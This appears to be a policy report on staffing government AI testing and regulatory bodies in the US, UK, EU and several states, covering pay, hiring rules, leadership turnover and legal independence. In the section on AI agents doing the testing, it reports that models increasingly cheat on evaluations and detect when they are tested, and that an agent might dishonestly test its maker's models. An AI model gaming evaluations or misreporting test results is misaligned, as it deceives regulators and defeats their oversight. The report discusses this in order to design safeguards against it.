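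The illustrative workload of 20 model reviews a year needed about 21 full-time staff, including lawyers and case officers. CAISSI's budget would therefore roughly cover the reviews, but leave nobody to develop new tests or investigate an incident. The whole $10 million would fund 19 people at METR's pay, taking $350,000 as typical, or fewer than ten at a million dollars each.

Eight times CAISSI's budget is $80 million, enough for about 266 specialists at the American cost. British costs are lower. A specialist paid £135,000 would cost UK AISI about £200,000 a year, including employer's tax, a similar allowance for overheads, and a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of base salary. UK AISI's *About* page gives its budget as £66 million a year, enough for about 330 such specialists.

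In fact the institute has a little over 100 technical staff. The rest of the money pays for policy and operations staff, computing power and grants, among other things. The institute spends up to £660,000 (about $885,000) per technical employee, and at that ratio CAISSI could support 11. CAISSI could probably support between 11 and 22, or possibly more if NIST covers some of the overheads.

A large government could afford to hire a hundred specialists at industry pay. At the median of $500,000, they would cost about $71 million a year with all employment costs included, less than Britain already spends on UK AISI. It would be harder to persuade legislators to pay each of them twice as much as a cabinet secretary.

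In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is nearly twice its current annual budget.

### Why some people take the pay cut

An engineer who left a median job at an AI company for the top of the General Schedule would lose about 60 per cent of their income. Some people accept cuts like this. In a 2024 Reuters report carried by Fox News, Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, said that experts from companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI were joining the institute "seeking more than a high salary" and wanted to help make the models safe.

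Hogarth was recruiting at the time, so the remark is partly an advertisement. But the institute can offer things that money doesn't easily buy. Its staff test unreleased models from several competing companies, which an employee of any one company can't do. They advise ministers directly and can publish their research. On the AI Security Institute's careers page, Yarin Gal, a former research director, says the institute is "situated at the centre of the action where true impact can be made".

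People also have selfish reasons to take these jobs. A recruiter told The Stack that a security clearance makes people more valuable to later employers, and two years of testing every major model would presumably do the same. Short terms also make the lower pay easier to accept, since someone who has already earned a lot can afford to earn less for a year or two.

Mahmood reports that the US Tech Force, which places technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. It was planning for cohorts of 1,000. But expressing interest requires no commitment, and most of these jobs involve ordinary government technology, so the number is weak evidence of how many people can evaluate frontier models.

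A public mission doesn't always make up for low pay. After Italy's data protection authority temporarily shut down ChatGPT in 2023, it tried to hire four AI experts. About a dozen candidates dropped out over pay and other issues, and the authority failed to get the people it wanted. Guido Scorza, a board member, told Reuters that the search had gone "worse than our low expectations". The authority offered regulatory work, without the research freedom or early access to models that UK AISI offers. Jobs at a licensing agency may be more like the Italian ones.

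The evidence on how long people stay is mostly anecdotal. UK AISI listed Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist in June 2026, but by November its careers page listed both Irving and Gal as former holders of their posts. Peter Wallich, once a senior risk adviser there, now works for an American non-profit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. At least two people moved from the EU AI Office to UK AISI in 2025, and at least one has moved in the other direction. CAISSI has also lost staff and stopped publishing its research, which removes one of the main reasons for a scientist to work there.

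Short terms also make recruitment harder. An agency with 100 specialists who each stay two years has to replace 50 of them every year, and in 2024 only nine new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into government. UK AISI's record suggests that one institute can recruit about 100 technical staff through its mission and the access it offers. If the United States and the EU each wanted a body of that size, the three would need about 300 people, equivalent to half of the 600 safety researchers counted in 2025. They would have to train people from neighbouring fields or pay much more, and probably both.

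### Could AI agents do some of the work?

An agency that can't hire enough engineers might use AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Schons and colleagues gave their three-day trial to agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, eight times each. Every attempt scored between 30 and 40 per cent, well below a pass. But those models date from summer 2025, and far more capable ones have replaced them, so the result is a poor guide to what a regulator could automate now.

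Running tests is the easiest part of the work to hand over to AI agents. UK AISI already publishes Inspect, a software tool for running evaluations. Agents could also write new test tasks, search the logs for odd behaviour and do a first review of a company's safety case. In the illustrative 30-day review, halving the time that engineers and evaluation scientists spend would save 47 of the 232 person-days, or about a fifth. The inspector would still have to interview the company's staff, and someone would still have to sign the decision and defend it in court.

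Automation may not relieve the worst shortage either. The employers MATS interviewed said AI was raising the standard they expected of human researchers. If agents take over the work of junior staff, a regulator will need fewer people, but they will be the senior ones it already struggles to find. It may also lose the junior posts where people learn the job.

Some public bodies are adopting AI tools, though not yet to police AI developers. The FDA introduced an AI assistant called Elsa in 2025 to help its reviewers read and summarise documents. In Britain, HM Treasury announced £60 million for a National Cyber Shield that will use AI agents to improve the country's defences, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI tools to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

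The FDA doesn't regulate the companies that build such assistants, but an AI regulator would, because the frontier developers make the best agents. The British package includes an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies could contribute twice as much as the government. The lab will study biological threats and won't regulate its suppliers, but a similar arrangement would be much harder to defend at a licensing agency.

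Independent evaluators already depend on the companies in this way. METR takes donations to fund its work, but AI companies have given it access to their models and free usage, which it has put toward engineering and research as well as evaluations. A regulator could at least pay the normal price instead of accepting free usage, but it would still depend on the companies. If a regulator had been running its tests on Anthropic's Fable in June, the export controls would have stopped its work.

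An agent also might not test its own maker's models honestly. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and recognise when they are being evaluated. A model that cheats on tests might also cheat when it runs them, and a regulator short of engineers would struggle to notice. Using one company's agent to test a rival's model avoids the conflict of interest, but the rival may refuse to give a competitor's product access to its unreleased work.

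A regulator could reduce these risks by running agents from several developers on computers it controls, comparing their results, and having people repeat a sample of the tests. It could also use openly available models, which nobody can switch off, though these are somewhat less capable. These precautions require skilled staff, so agents could probably help an agency of 30 specialists do the work of a larger one, but they could not replace the specialists entirely.

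## Can the United States government hire them?

A federal agency that used AI agents for much of its testing would still need senior specialists, and it would have to recruit them under civil service rules. Congress began writing those rules in 1883 to stop politicians from handing out jobs to their supporters. They suit jobs that agencies have filled many times before, but testing frontier models barely existed as a job five years ago.

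### A standard hire, step by step

To hire an evaluation scientist, a manager at a federal testing office gets approval and funding for the post, then agrees on a description of the duties with the personnel office. The personnel office matches the description to an official job category and a grade, which together set the pay. The nearest categories are computer scientist and IT specialist, and neither describes the job well.

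The agency then advertises on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site. Personnel staff check who meets the minimum requirements, score those who do and sort them into bands. Within each band, eligible military veterans go ahead of everyone else. The personnel staff may know little about AI, so they can easily rank someone with a careful CV above a better researcher. The manager receives a list of the top candidates, called a certificate, and normally has to choose from it. The chosen candidate gets a provisional offer, goes through a background check and an ethics review, and then gets a start date.

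The hiring process takes about 100 days, according to *US Tech Force*, an early 2026 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI. The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has long had a target of 80 days. A security clearance takes the average new employee another two to six months, and longer with complications such as foreign business ties. Some of that can overlap with the hiring process, but a post that needs a clearance could still easily take six months to fill, and a good candidate will probably have had several other offers by then.

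The law causes only part of the delay. The Institute for Law & AI points out that political appointees have sometimes received clearances in weeks or days because someone influential wanted them to start quickly. Agencies can also grant interim clearances, which let people start work while the full investigation continues. They do so unevenly, perhaps because they overestimate the chance that the final clearance will be denied.

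### The ways round it

Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip scoring and ranking applicants. The agency must still advertise the job, but it can then offer it to any qualified applicant without giving veterans preference. OPM grants the authority for a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need, and Mahmood notes that it runs through 2028 for AI posts. Because it can lead to a permanent job, it is the most useful of these routes for an agency that wants career staff.

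Direct-hire authority covers fewer jobs than "AI posts" suggests. OPM granted it for six job categories. *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, an April 2024 report by the White House's AI and Tech Talent Task Force, lists them as IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers, data scientists, operations researchers, and management and programme analysts. Virologists are not on the list, so a testing office would need some other authority to hire one quickly. Direct hire also doesn't change pay, the background check or the clearance. About 30 per cent of federal advertisements for AI-related jobs used it in its first few months.

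The excepted service covers posts outside the competitive system. Agencies can approach the person they want without having to rate and rank everyone else. Government lawyers are already in it, so an AI regulator could hire its legal staff this way without special permission. OPM can add other posts through categories known as Schedule A and Schedule B, and Congress can put a whole agency in the excepted service, as it did with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But veterans' preference still applies to most of these posts in some form. Many of the appointments are also temporary, and their holders usually can't move into a permanent competitive job without applying like anybody else.

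Special pay authorities let agencies pay specialists more, but an overall cap limits the increase. According to Mahmood, an agency can give an employee a yearly award of up to $10,000, or $25,000 with OPM's approval. It can also pay bonuses of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with OPM's approval. For a specialist at the 2025 General Schedule maximum of $195,200, a 25 per cent bonus brings the total to $244,000. A 50 per cent bonus would bring it to $292,800, but the overall cap of $250,600 would leave the specialist with little more than half of the bonus. Critical position pay can exceed the cap, but the law limits it to 800 posts across the government.

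Congress can do more. It has let the main banking regulators set their own pay since 1989, and the Securities and Exchange Commission since 2002. Mahmood suggests copying a Pentagon scheme for "highly qualified experts", so that each agency head could hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal hiring and pay rules. Twenty experts would nearly double CAISI's staff but would not be enough to staff a full licensing agency.

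Term appointments last a fixed time, often two to four years. Agencies find them easier to approve than permanent posts, and they suit people who want to serve temporarily before returning to industry. But if a security clearance takes six months and the agency doesn't use interim clearances, someone on a two-year term could spend a quarter of it unable to do the classified part of the job.

### The AI Talent Surge

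The Biden administration tried most of these routes at once. Its October 2023 executive order on AI launched a National AI Talent Surge, which was meant to help agencies use AI, build their capacity to regulate it, and support research. Only the regulatory aim has much to do with a licensing or safety regime. The Surge's totals also include "AI-enabling" staff such as product managers, lawyers and technical recruiters, so they overstate the number of AI specialists.

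Agencies had plenty of applicants. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force reported that in the month after the order, applications to participating programmes almost quadrupled on average. At one recruitment fair, 32 agencies offered about 100 jobs to 4,500 people and made more than 100 hires. By the end of March 2024, agencies had hired over 150 people directly, and 22 more had come through special programmes. Civilian agencies planned to add more than 500 people by September 2025 and reported that they would need another 350.

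The government hired fewer people than it wanted. The Institute for Law & AI puts the total at around 250 in the year to October 2024. According to a Stanford Law School notice, Daniel Ho, a law professor there who praised the use of direct hire, had warned that the surge could turn into a "talent blip" without a forecast of what agencies needed and an official job category for AI.

OPM had authorised the Surge's excepted appointments specifically to carry out Biden's order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. The following month the administration told agencies to dismiss staff still on probation, which normally lasts a year in the competitive service and up to two in the excepted service. Probationary staff are the easiest to remove because they have few rights of appeal, and many of the Surge's recruits were new enough to still be on probation. The US Digital Service, which had recruited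 for the Surge, became the US DOGE Service, the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. That February it dismissed dozens of staff who predated the change, and another 21 resigned together.

Some of the 250 kept their jobs, though it is unclear how many. The US Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship that took part in the Surge, recruited about 70 people in 2024. In July 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026) covered a graduation. The graduates must have been mostly 2024 recruits, since the programme had not taken in a new class under Trump. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, told them, "This government has starved for talent".

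Candidates who remember the federal job cuts of 2025 will want to know whether a government job will last past the next election. Faster hiring rules don't make the job more secure, and the candidates most likely to ask about security are those who already have good jobs.

### The Tech Force

In December 2025 OPM launched the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit 1,000 mostly early-career technologists. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) reported that more than 300,000 people had left the federal government that year. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026), the administration had pushed out almost 20,000 technology staff, so a full cohort would replace about one in twenty of them.

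OPM advertises the jobs, tests the applicants, and sends agencies lists of those who pass. The agencies do the hiring and pay the salaries. Recruits join under Schedule A for two years. Managers on leave from their companies supervise some of the teams, but the recruits are ordinary federal employees.

OPM wanted 1,000 hires by the end of March. By then just under 10,000 people had applied, fewer than a third of those who had expressed interest, according to Federal News Network's *First Look* (2026). The first three lists OPM sent out had 717 names, according to figures in FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. By mid-November about 500 people were at work, Kupor said at a conference covered in FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

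| Date (2026) | Stage | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Expressed interest | More than 35,000 | Mahmood |
| March | Applied | Just under 10,000 | Federal News Network |
| April | On the first three lists | 717 | FedScoop |
| May | Hired | 180–200 | Nextgov/FCW |
| May | At work | 10 | Nextgov/FCW |
| June | At work | About 60 | FedScoop |
| November | At work | About 500 | FedScoop |

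By May, agencies had chosen nearly 200 people, but only ten had started. The excepted service had let agencies skip the ranking, but it doesn't shorten the later stages of hiring, where the recruits were stuck. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained in June that bringing people on board took too long even when the Tech Force supplied the candidates.

Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that personnel officials had also been confused about which rules applied. Agencies normally must give priority to qualified federal workers who have been laid off, for instance, but not under the authority the Tech Force uses. Many officials had never hired from a central list. In August, Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval programme for cloud software, wrote on LinkedIn that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult for the Tech Force. His agency put him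 on temporary leave over the post, which may discourage other officials from describing such problems publicly.

Since June the programme has added almost 90 people a month. At that rate it will reach 1,000 around May 2027, more than a year late. It is still hiring much faster than the Talent Surge, which took a year to hire 250. OPM says it will meet its goal, and Kupor plans more recruitment for particular departments, modelled on a scheme for NASA that began in March.

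Some people chosen for the Tech Force may never be hired, as happened with the Presidential Management Fellowship, which brought graduates into government. OPM chose the fellowship's finalists and left agencies to hire them, and the Tech Force divides the work similarly. The Institute for Law & AI found that, on average, half of the finalists never got a federal job in the ten years before the administration closed the programme in 2025. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and some finalists probably gave up waiting. Agencies in the Tech Force have to pay salaries from their existing budgets. Mahmood proposes that Congress spend $50 million to cover a third of the cost.

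The Tech Force would help an AI regulator only modestly. It exists mainly to modernise the government's systems, and its published list of projects does not include testing frontier models. The Institute for Law & AI thinks such work would fit the programme and might attract better applicants. The programme also recruits mostly junior people, though the shortage is worst among senior ones. The first recruit to start at OPM itself had left college the year before.

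The recruits' pay could make the senior shortage harder to fix. They earn between $150,000 and $200,000, according to Nextgov/FCW, and enter at GS-14, the second-highest grade on the General Schedule. A person familiar with the programme said applicants lacked the experience usual at that grade. An experienced evaluation scientist on the ordinary scale can't earn much more than these recruits, so agencies would have to use the bonuses, or critical position pay, to keep the people who supervise them.

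The programme doesn't expect its recruits to stay, so keeping them is a separate problem. The older Digital Corps pays its fellows much less, starting at $86,000 in Washington, but is meant to lead to a permanent post. A House bill would give fellows a quicker route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). The president could do something similar without Congress by granting "non-competitive eligibility", which lets an agency hire former fellows into the competitive service without a competition. The government already gives this eligibility to returning Peace Corps volunteers. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that it last three years, long enough for someone to work at a company and come back.

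### What happened to CAISSI

CAISI needs these people more than any other office, and money has been a constraint from the start. In March 2026 Mahmood put its staff at 20 to 30 full-time employees, many with experience at frontier developers, universities or start-ups. It had received $30 million since its founding and had no regular annual appropriation. The $10 million a year that ABC News reported is probably the same money spread over three years.

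The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave this small group 15 tasks, by the count in Mahmood's brief, ranging from tests for chemical and biological risks to standards for secure data centres. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had already given it half a dozen broad duties. That is one or two people for each task, not counting the June 2026 order on access to unreleased models. Mahmood proposes raising the budget to between $50 million and $100 million a year and giving CAISSI first pick of the Tech Force.

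Its leadership has been unstable too. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025. Collin Burns lasted a few days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, after roughly as long as it takes to fill an ordinary federal vacancy. The Commerce Department told Axios then that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was still filling in.

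CAISSI stopped publishing its evaluations in June 2026. ABC News reported that by August members of Congress were asking why, and OpenAI was urging policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may simply want a competent tester, but it may also prefer a voluntary federal tester to a regulator with powers.

In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the reason was trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department. CAISSI has 20 to 30 people, so the move would take at least a tenth of its staff. Lutnick reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISSI at about the time Fall was appointed, so Fall may never have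 been fully in charge.

ABC News's account of an informal reporting line to the White House relies on two anonymous former officials. Critics fear the White House could change or soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money.

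CAISSI had little legal independence to lose. No statute establishes it, its directors have had no fixed term, and its parent department answers to the president. It did have some distance from the White House and a habit of publishing, which let outsiders check its work. It stopped publishing months before the reported October move, so the move can't have been the cause, although White House officials may already have been involved by then.

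The argument for the more hopeful reading is that the White House now makes the decisions about access to models, and a testing office is not much use if nobody there listens to it. An office can also gain influence while becoming less candid. But by November the centre had received no extra money, still had no permanent head, and had published no new evaluations. So far, that record supports the critics. If a properly funded CAISSI published results unwelcome to the administration, that would be good evidence against them.

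The arrangement also makes the director's job harder to fill. A candidate would have to work with the head of NIST, the Commerce Secretary, Kratsios and Cairncross. In October Trump also named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his "AI czar" to coordinate the whole government's work on AI. Few senior researchers would give up a large salary without knowing which of these people could overrule them.

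### Can the law protect a qualified leader?

For most of a century, Congress could bar the president from removing the heads of some agencies without a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*. It overruled that decision by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

*Trump v. Slaughter* concerned Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who leads an agency that uses that power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the powers that the court counted as executive: making binding rules, deciding cases within the agency, and suing in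 federal court. An AI licensing agency would almost certainly need the first two, and probably the third.

The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it upheld the protection of the Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that the court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a governor Trump had tried to dismiss, keep her job while the lower courts decide her case. A new AI commission would have no historical tradition, so it is hard to see how it could claim the same exception.

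Congress could therefore require the head of an AI agency to be an expert, as it does for aviation, but it probably could not stop a president from dismissing that expert. This matters more for the design of an agency than for CAISI, whose director never had such protection, so a ruling the other way would not have kept Burns in the job.

The decision's effect on lower-level staff is less clear. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court did not decide whether the president can directly remove "inferior officers", who work under the head of an agency. It also suggests that the decision may affect the job protection of ordinary civil servants. If an AI agency had a political head and career scientists who signed the technical findings, its credibility would depend on those scientists being hard to fire. Career scientists are hard to fire for now, at least after their probation,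 but later cases could change that.

The Congressional Research Service describes other tools that Congress still has. Congress can require Senate confirmation for the agency's leaders, including some less senior ones, and can set procedures that the agency must follow before it acts. For example, it could require an AI agency to publish a signed technical assessment with every licensing decision. A president could still fire the person who signed it, but the assessment would already be public.

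Congress could also require a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote, before a commission acts. A supermajority rule would prevent a president's party from deciding everything alone. The drawback is that such rules can leave a commission unable to act. The National Labor Relations Board couldn't decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump's dismissal of one member left it with too few. If an AI licensing agency couldn't vote, it would block every new model, and companies would soon demand its abolition. If companies could instead release models unless the agency objected, they could release any model until the Senate confirmed a new member.

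Some members of Congress may not want to give strong licensing powers to an agency that every future president will control. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, observed that Congress might never have given existing agencies so much power if it had known presidents would control them. He added that Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take the power back. That is a reason to settle an AI agency's powers carefully at the start.

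### State offices

*Slaughter* concerns the federal executive, so states can still protect their own officials as far as their constitutions allow. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and they also need people who can understand what developers send them.

California mostly gave the work to existing bodies. Developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which spends most of its time on wildfires, floods and earthquakes. The state attorney general, who enforces the law in court, is elected, so neither the president nor the governor can fire them for bringing an unwelcome case. But neither office began with a team that could judge whether a model had deceived its developer, and the law does not specify how many technical staff they should have.

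New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, puts a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. The department already supervises banks and insurers and charges them for the cost, so it has experience examining complicated companies and a source of funding that doesn't depend on the yearly budget. Finding specialists would be harder than paying for them. Ten specialists, at the $300,000 full annual cost assumed earlier for CAISSI, would cost $3 million a year. If ten developers split that equally, each would pay $300,000, which is less than many of them pay one engineer.

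Illinois will rely partly on outside auditors, since it requires large developers to have independent audits from 2028. Its officials will still need to be able to judge the quality of those audits.

All three states will be recruiting from the same few hundred people as the federal government, and it would be wasteful for each to build its own laboratory. They could use CAISI's test results instead and spend their money on investigators and lawyers, but only if CAISI resumes publishing those results or agrees to share them.

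## Why did Britain recruit faster than the European Union?

Britain and the EU began looking for AI specialists within a year of each other. By August 2025 UK AISI employed about 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. That autumn the EU AI Office had a little over 125 staff in total, even though, unlike UK AISI, it had a law to enforce.

This comparison is close to a natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher give similar groups different treatment. But it can't show how much each difference mattered, because there are only two cases and they differ in pay, hiring speed, nationality rules, location, budget and the work itself. The difference in work complicates the comparison most, because someone who would enjoy trying to break an unreleased model may not want to enforce a law, wherever the job is based. Risto Uuk, who follows the AI Act for the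 Future of Life Institute, raised this with Transformer, noting that UK AISI's staff "are not even part of a regulatory environment".

The two bodies also started with different numbers of staff. UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which began work in mid-2023 with almost none. The EU AI Office took over an existing directorate of the European Commission, so many of its 125 staff were not new recruits.

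A fairer comparison is between UK AISI's technical staff and the EU AI Office's safety unit, which started from nothing in June 2024. UK AISI took about 26 months to reach 90 technical staff. After 25 months the EU unit had 38 people, not all of them technical, according to an official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Some technologists work elsewhere in the EU AI Office, which narrows the gap, but Britain still seems to have recruited about twice as fast.

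### Britain's exceptions to open competition

By law, British civil servants must normally win their jobs on merit in a fair and open competition. An independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, enforces this rule and can exempt an appointment if the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten categories of exemption, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. UK AISI seems to have relied mainly on temporary appointments.

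Departments can make most temporary appointments themselves, usually for up to two years, according to a review by the Civil Service Commission (2024). They need the Commission's advance approval for posts at or above Pay Band 2, roughly the rank of a director, and for anyone who earns at least that grade's minimum salary. The salary rule covers AI specialists who earn as much as a director without managing anyone, so UK AISI would have had to apply separately for each one.

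UK AISI took this problem to the regulator in 2024. The people it wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The two bodies agreed to try "class approvals", in which the regulator approves a number of appointments in advance and sets conditions on the type of role and how UK AISI recruits for it. UK AISI can then make appointments that meet those conditions without asking again. Candidates still go through several technical and behavioural interviews. UK AISI reports on the appointments, and the regulator checks that it has kept to the conditions. The regulator approved a small number of appointments at first and raised the number as its confidence grew.

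Publication is another safeguard. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whom UK AISI appointed this way, each for 24 months and most between April and September 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer and several software engineers. The other 18 people listed are secondees to other programmes. The list leaves out anyone whose name the government withheld for confidentiality, so UK AISI may have made more such appointments.

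The regulator has since extended the approach to other organisations but hasn't named them. The 18 secondees include academics at the Foreign Office, a school improvement adviser at the Department for Education and lawyers at the competition authority. Some of these secondment schemes may have begun independently of UK AISI's pilot.

Class approvals can't explain UK AISI's first hiring successes, which came earlier. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* reports that less than three months after its founding, UK AISI had hired people with a combined 50 years of technical experience at frontier developers. The AI Security Institute's own early count was over 30 technical staff. Ordinary two-year appointments may have been enough to hire many of them. In August 2024 the institute's parent department, the Department for Science,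 Innovation and Technology (DSIT), answered a request for figures on appointments by exception. DSIT's *Response* (2024) lists 13 in July and three in August up to the date of the reply, and says many recent ones were technical staff for the institute. Class approvals probably helped more later, as UK AISI grew from 30 technical staff to 90.

### Who joined UK AISI and who has left

Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become UK AISI's chief scientist. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Other staff came from universities and the intelligence agencies. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who went to Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. He leads a team that tries to trick models into giving dangerous answers. Some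 of his colleagues call their time there a "tour of duty".

Davies could join because the UK AI Security Institute's nationality rules for technical posts are loose. For other posts, the institute requires candidates to meet the normal civil service rules, for instance by being Commonwealth citizens or having the right to stay in Britain permanently.

UK AISI's growth has slowed since 2025. In July 2026 DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had "grown to over a 100 technical staff", perhaps a dozen more than a year earlier. The New York Times' figure of roughly 100 employees in May probably also covers only technical staff, since the institute advertised a post that spring as supporting about 250 people. In November its careers page listed an opening for a workplace technology engineer but none for researchers. The institute may have reached its intended size, or it may have run short of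 money or candidates.

The institute has had three directors in less than three years, one of them an interim. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, moved to a more senior post at DSIT in 2025. His interim replacement, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete is a technology entrepreneur and former political adviser who helped to set up the institute.

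Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, had also been the prime minister's AI adviser since August 2025, when she succeeded Matt Clifford. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced on 23 September that she would give up both full-time jobs at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She remains an adviser to the government and is taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser to the prime minister but did not name a new chief technology officer. Irving has also left his post, so UK AISI lost two of its most senior technical leaders within about six months.

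### How the EU AI Office hires

Permanent officials of the European Commission normally enter through EU-wide competitions, which can take a year or more. To get specialists sooner, the EU AI Office can hire temporary agents and contract agents. Temporary agents fill posts in the staffing plan that the Council and the European Parliament approve with the annual budget. Contract agents don't need one of those posts, though the Commission still has to fund their jobs. Both can usually stay for at most about six years, much longer than the 24 months UK AISI offers, so job security probably isn't what puts candidates off.

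The EU AI Office can attract good people. The European Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for it in two rounds of hiring in March and July 2024. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK AISI.

However, the citizenship requirement limits whom it can hire. The EU's staff rules allow exceptions, but an exception for a prominent post can cause a political row. In July 2023 the European Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American economist at Yale, as its chief competition economist. President Emmanuel Macron of France and many members of the European Parliament objected to appointing a non-EU citizen, and some of them also objected to her past consulting for big technology companies. She withdrew about a week later.

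EU institutions also face pressure to balance the 27 nationalities among their staff. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he did not think any fixed rule required this, but that there was an "implicit political desire" for a diverse staff. The staff rules call for recruitment on the broadest possible geographical basis but forbid institutions to reserve a post for any one nationality. Even a mild preference for balance could lead a unit of about 40 people to miss out on a good candidate.

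The procedures take several months, and Uuk said that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. His employer campaigns for strict AI rules, so he has a reason to want a bigger office. But the office also filled two senior posts late, which suggests that the process is slow.

The first was head of the safety unit. In June 2024 the news outlet Contexte reported that the job would go to Dragoș Tudorache, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament (cited in Table.Media, *Executive Moves*, 2024). He did not get it, and the post stayed empty for 18 months. In December 2025 it went to Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 2025).

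Applications for the other post, lead scientific adviser, closed in December 2024. The European Commission announced the choice of Alessandro Abate in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), only days before the office could begin fining companies. Abate is an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems.

A shortage of European AI researchers could explain the delay in appointing Abate, but it does little to explain the 18 months without a head of safety, since Brussels has plenty of people with long experience in digital policy. Slow procedure or disagreement over whom to appoint seems a more likely cause, unless the European Commission spent most of that time looking for a scientist.

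### How many people enforce the EU's rules?

In autumn 2025 the EU AI Office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have given it about 160 staff. In July 2026 it had 145, so it had grown by no more than 20 in about ten months, though it may have hired more than that and lost some.

The safety unit, which evaluates general-purpose models, has about 40 people. Soares puts the number at 38, and Stan (2026) counted 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Earlier in the year, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a parliamentary reply that it was over 40, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Another 34 people work on regulation and compliance, but they also deal with other parts of the AI Act.

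| Date | UK AISI | EU AI Office | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | About 250, of whom about 90 technical | | Transformer |
| Autumn 2025 | | Over 125 | Transformer |
| July 2026 | Over 100 technical | | DSIT |
| July 2026 | | 145, of whom 38 in safety and 34 in compliance | Soares |

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 staff between them. By July 2026 they had 72. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, in a report that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* summarises.

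The European Commission has proposed 38 more posts. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) described this expansion as already under way, but an official told Soares that the posts still depended on the 2027 budget. Even if the two units got all 38, they would have 110 people, a little over half of Voss's figure.

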